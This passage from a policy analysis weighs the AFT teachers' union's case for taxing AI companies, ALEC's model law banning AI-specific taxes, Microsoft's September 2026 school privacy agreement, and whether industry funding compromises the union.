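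The argument about China depends on where the government collects the tax. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting it at the point of sale. A Chinese company that sold AI to an American customer would then owe the same tax as OpenAI, though the government might not be able to collect it. Free Chinese models are a bigger problem, because an American company can run one without buying any tokens. Lawmakers who want to answer Rounds have to tax that use as well, as Casar tries to do in his bill.

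Companies could also warn that customers would end up paying the tax. They would often be right, as Google's fee on British advertisers shows. Supporters could respond by proposing a tax on profits, which is harder to pass on, or a rate low enough that the cost to a school is trivial.

### The ALEC model law

In July 2025, ten months before Weingarten's speech, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and companies, adopted a model bill against AI taxes, the Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act. It has no legal force until a state legislature passes it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an anti-tax advocacy group, drafted the text and published it in *Taxing Bias* (2025).

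The model law would ban taxes that apply only to AI or that charge AI more than comparable software. It would specifically prohibit taxing the computing power used for AI, adding an extra tax to AI subscriptions, and taxing income from AI differently from income from other digital services. The table shows how its wording applies to the union's options.

| What the union would tax | Likely result under the model law |
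|---|---|
| Earnings | Allowed if the tax covers all of a technology company's profit |
| AI-driven profits | Banned |
| Data-center operations | Allowed for all data centers; banned for AI data centers alone |
| Hardware | Allowed for computers in general; probably banned for AI chips alone |
| Data processing | A token tax would be banned; a tax on all cloud computing would be allowed |
| Large-scale automation systems | Unclear, because many of these systems are ordinary machines |

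A state with this law could therefore still tax Big Tech if it chose companies by size or industry instead of their use of AI. Washington's surcharge would probably survive because it treats AI like other computing. Virginia's electricity tax, which covers every data center, probably would too.

The drafters justified the ban by arguing that special taxes distort the market, discourage innovation and make a state less competitive. They also wanted Congress to ban such taxes. Tax neutrality is a sound principle, but the drafters applied it only between AI and other software, while the AFT is concerned about competition between software and people. An employer that pays a clerk $50,000 owes $3,825 in federal payroll taxes, but no equivalent tax on $50,000 of AI services. A supporter of the tech tax can therefore argue that a modest charge on AI would make the tax system more neutral.

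The model law would also be easy to undo. A state legislature generally can't bind its successors, so lawmakers who wanted an AI tax could repeal the ban in the same bill. The ban's main effect would be political, since lawmakers would have to vote to remove a protection that companies had come to rely on. A federal ban would be a much greater obstacle because a state could not repeal it.

### What Microsoft agreed to in September

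Microsoft has made binding promises to the union about privacy and safety. Weingarten and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, signed the agreement on September 7, 2026, and announced it two days later with Michael Mulgrew, head of the United Federation of Teachers. The legal parties to it are Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, the training center that Microsoft helps fund.

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) does not mention a tax. Microsoft did not agree to accept one, and the AFT did not agree to stop asking for one. The main terms require Microsoft to:

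- keep data from students and educators out of AI training, even after removing names, with a narrow exception for safety systems;
- never sell that data or use it for advertising;
- avoid logging keystrokes, and avoid collecting biometric data such as face or voice prints, unless the school approves in writing;
- offer no chatbot features that simulate friendship or encourage emotional dependence;
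- tell a school about a data breach within 72 hours;
- pay for an independent study of how well its products work for different groups of students.

The last of these is hard to reconcile with the union's own plan, which would ban industry money from research on AI in schools. To limit the risk of industry influence, the agreement lets the Academy or an independent university choose the researchers and gives Microsoft no control over what they publish. If the AFT accepts those terms for research a company funds voluntarily, it would find it hard to object to research funded by a compulsory tax.

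The protections are narrower than Weingarten implied when she called them "iron-clad" in the AFT press release. They cover AI products that Microsoft designs and markets mainly for education, but not general-purpose office, search and cloud products, even when schools use them. A district also has to ask for the terms. Once they are in its contract, the district can cancel or seek damages if Microsoft breaks them and fails to fix the problem. K-12 Dive reported that districts could add the terms to existing contracts from November 1 without renegotiating.

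The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice. The bans on selling data and using it for training continue permanently. But Microsoft may still use technical data about how people use its products to improve them, once it has removed identifying details. Sparks cited research showing that AI can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining small clues.

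The deal probably cost Microsoft far less than a tax would. Weingarten called it "hard-fought", and she had said in May that the companies were slow to accept the standards because doing so would mean changing their products. But Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* describes the commitments as principles the company has "long championed". Microsoft can also use the commitments to market its products to schools that are nervous about AI, a benefit it would not get from a tax.

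Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had "expressed willingness" to sign something similar. Anthropic said it had been working with the union on the standard and looked forward to continuing, but did not commit to signing. In July the company had promised to align a product for teachers with the union's standards. A month later it warned that teachers who uploaded student work might still need their district's approval under federal privacy law, Sparks reported.

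### Whether company money weakens the union

Some critics on the left think the union is too close to the companies to confront them. In October 2026, the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* objected that Microsoft had made the deal with an organization it funds, and that the union's members had no vote on it. It also argued that the limits on using AI to grade, discipline or monitor students restrict teachers and "impose nothing on Microsoft".

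That last claim is only partly right. The Academy is responsible for telling teachers not to let AI grade or discipline students without human review, but the ban on keystroke logging and constant attention monitoring does bind Microsoft. The criticisms of the product exclusions and the two-year term are accurate. Delegates did not vote on the agreement, which did not yet exist when they endorsed the Academy in July.

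An earlier complaint was about secrecy. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), compiled from public sources for AFT members, reported that the union had not published its contracts with technology companies or a full account of the money and services involved. Without these documents, members can't check whether a grant comes with conditions.

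Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, was friendlier. According to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* (2026), it praised the unions for the September agreement and blamed Congress for leaving the job to them, but also questioned whether schools should use AI products at all. The AFT would find it hard to do the same because it runs an academy for teaching with AI.

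Weingarten responds that the companies have stayed out of the curriculum and that the union can both work with them and restrain them. In May she told Sparks that she wanted the industry "to not have this overwhelming influence" over legislatures. On the Microsoft deal, she argued that enforceable terms were better than getting "angrier and angrier". Mulgrew still supported New York City's ban on student AI after the deal because he wanted trained teachers to examine the products first.

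The union's conduct mostly supports her, since the companies' money did not stop it from backing taxes on the industry. It proposed the tax ten months after accepting the money, and it endorsed Casar's bill about a month before signing with Microsoft. The bill sets a minimum tax of 3 percent of AI revenue, so a company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year. The three companies together give the Academy an average of $4.6 million a year, or about $2.50 for each AFT member.

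The companies' funding could still have influenced the union without silencing it. The union never asked its partners to support the tax, even while it spent months negotiating with them over privacy. It may have judged that they would refuse, or that raising the tax would make it lose the privacy terms. It may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with its funders. The public record doesn't show which of these reasons applied. The AFT could reduce the doubt by publishing its contracts with the companies and asking all three to state their position on Casar's bill.
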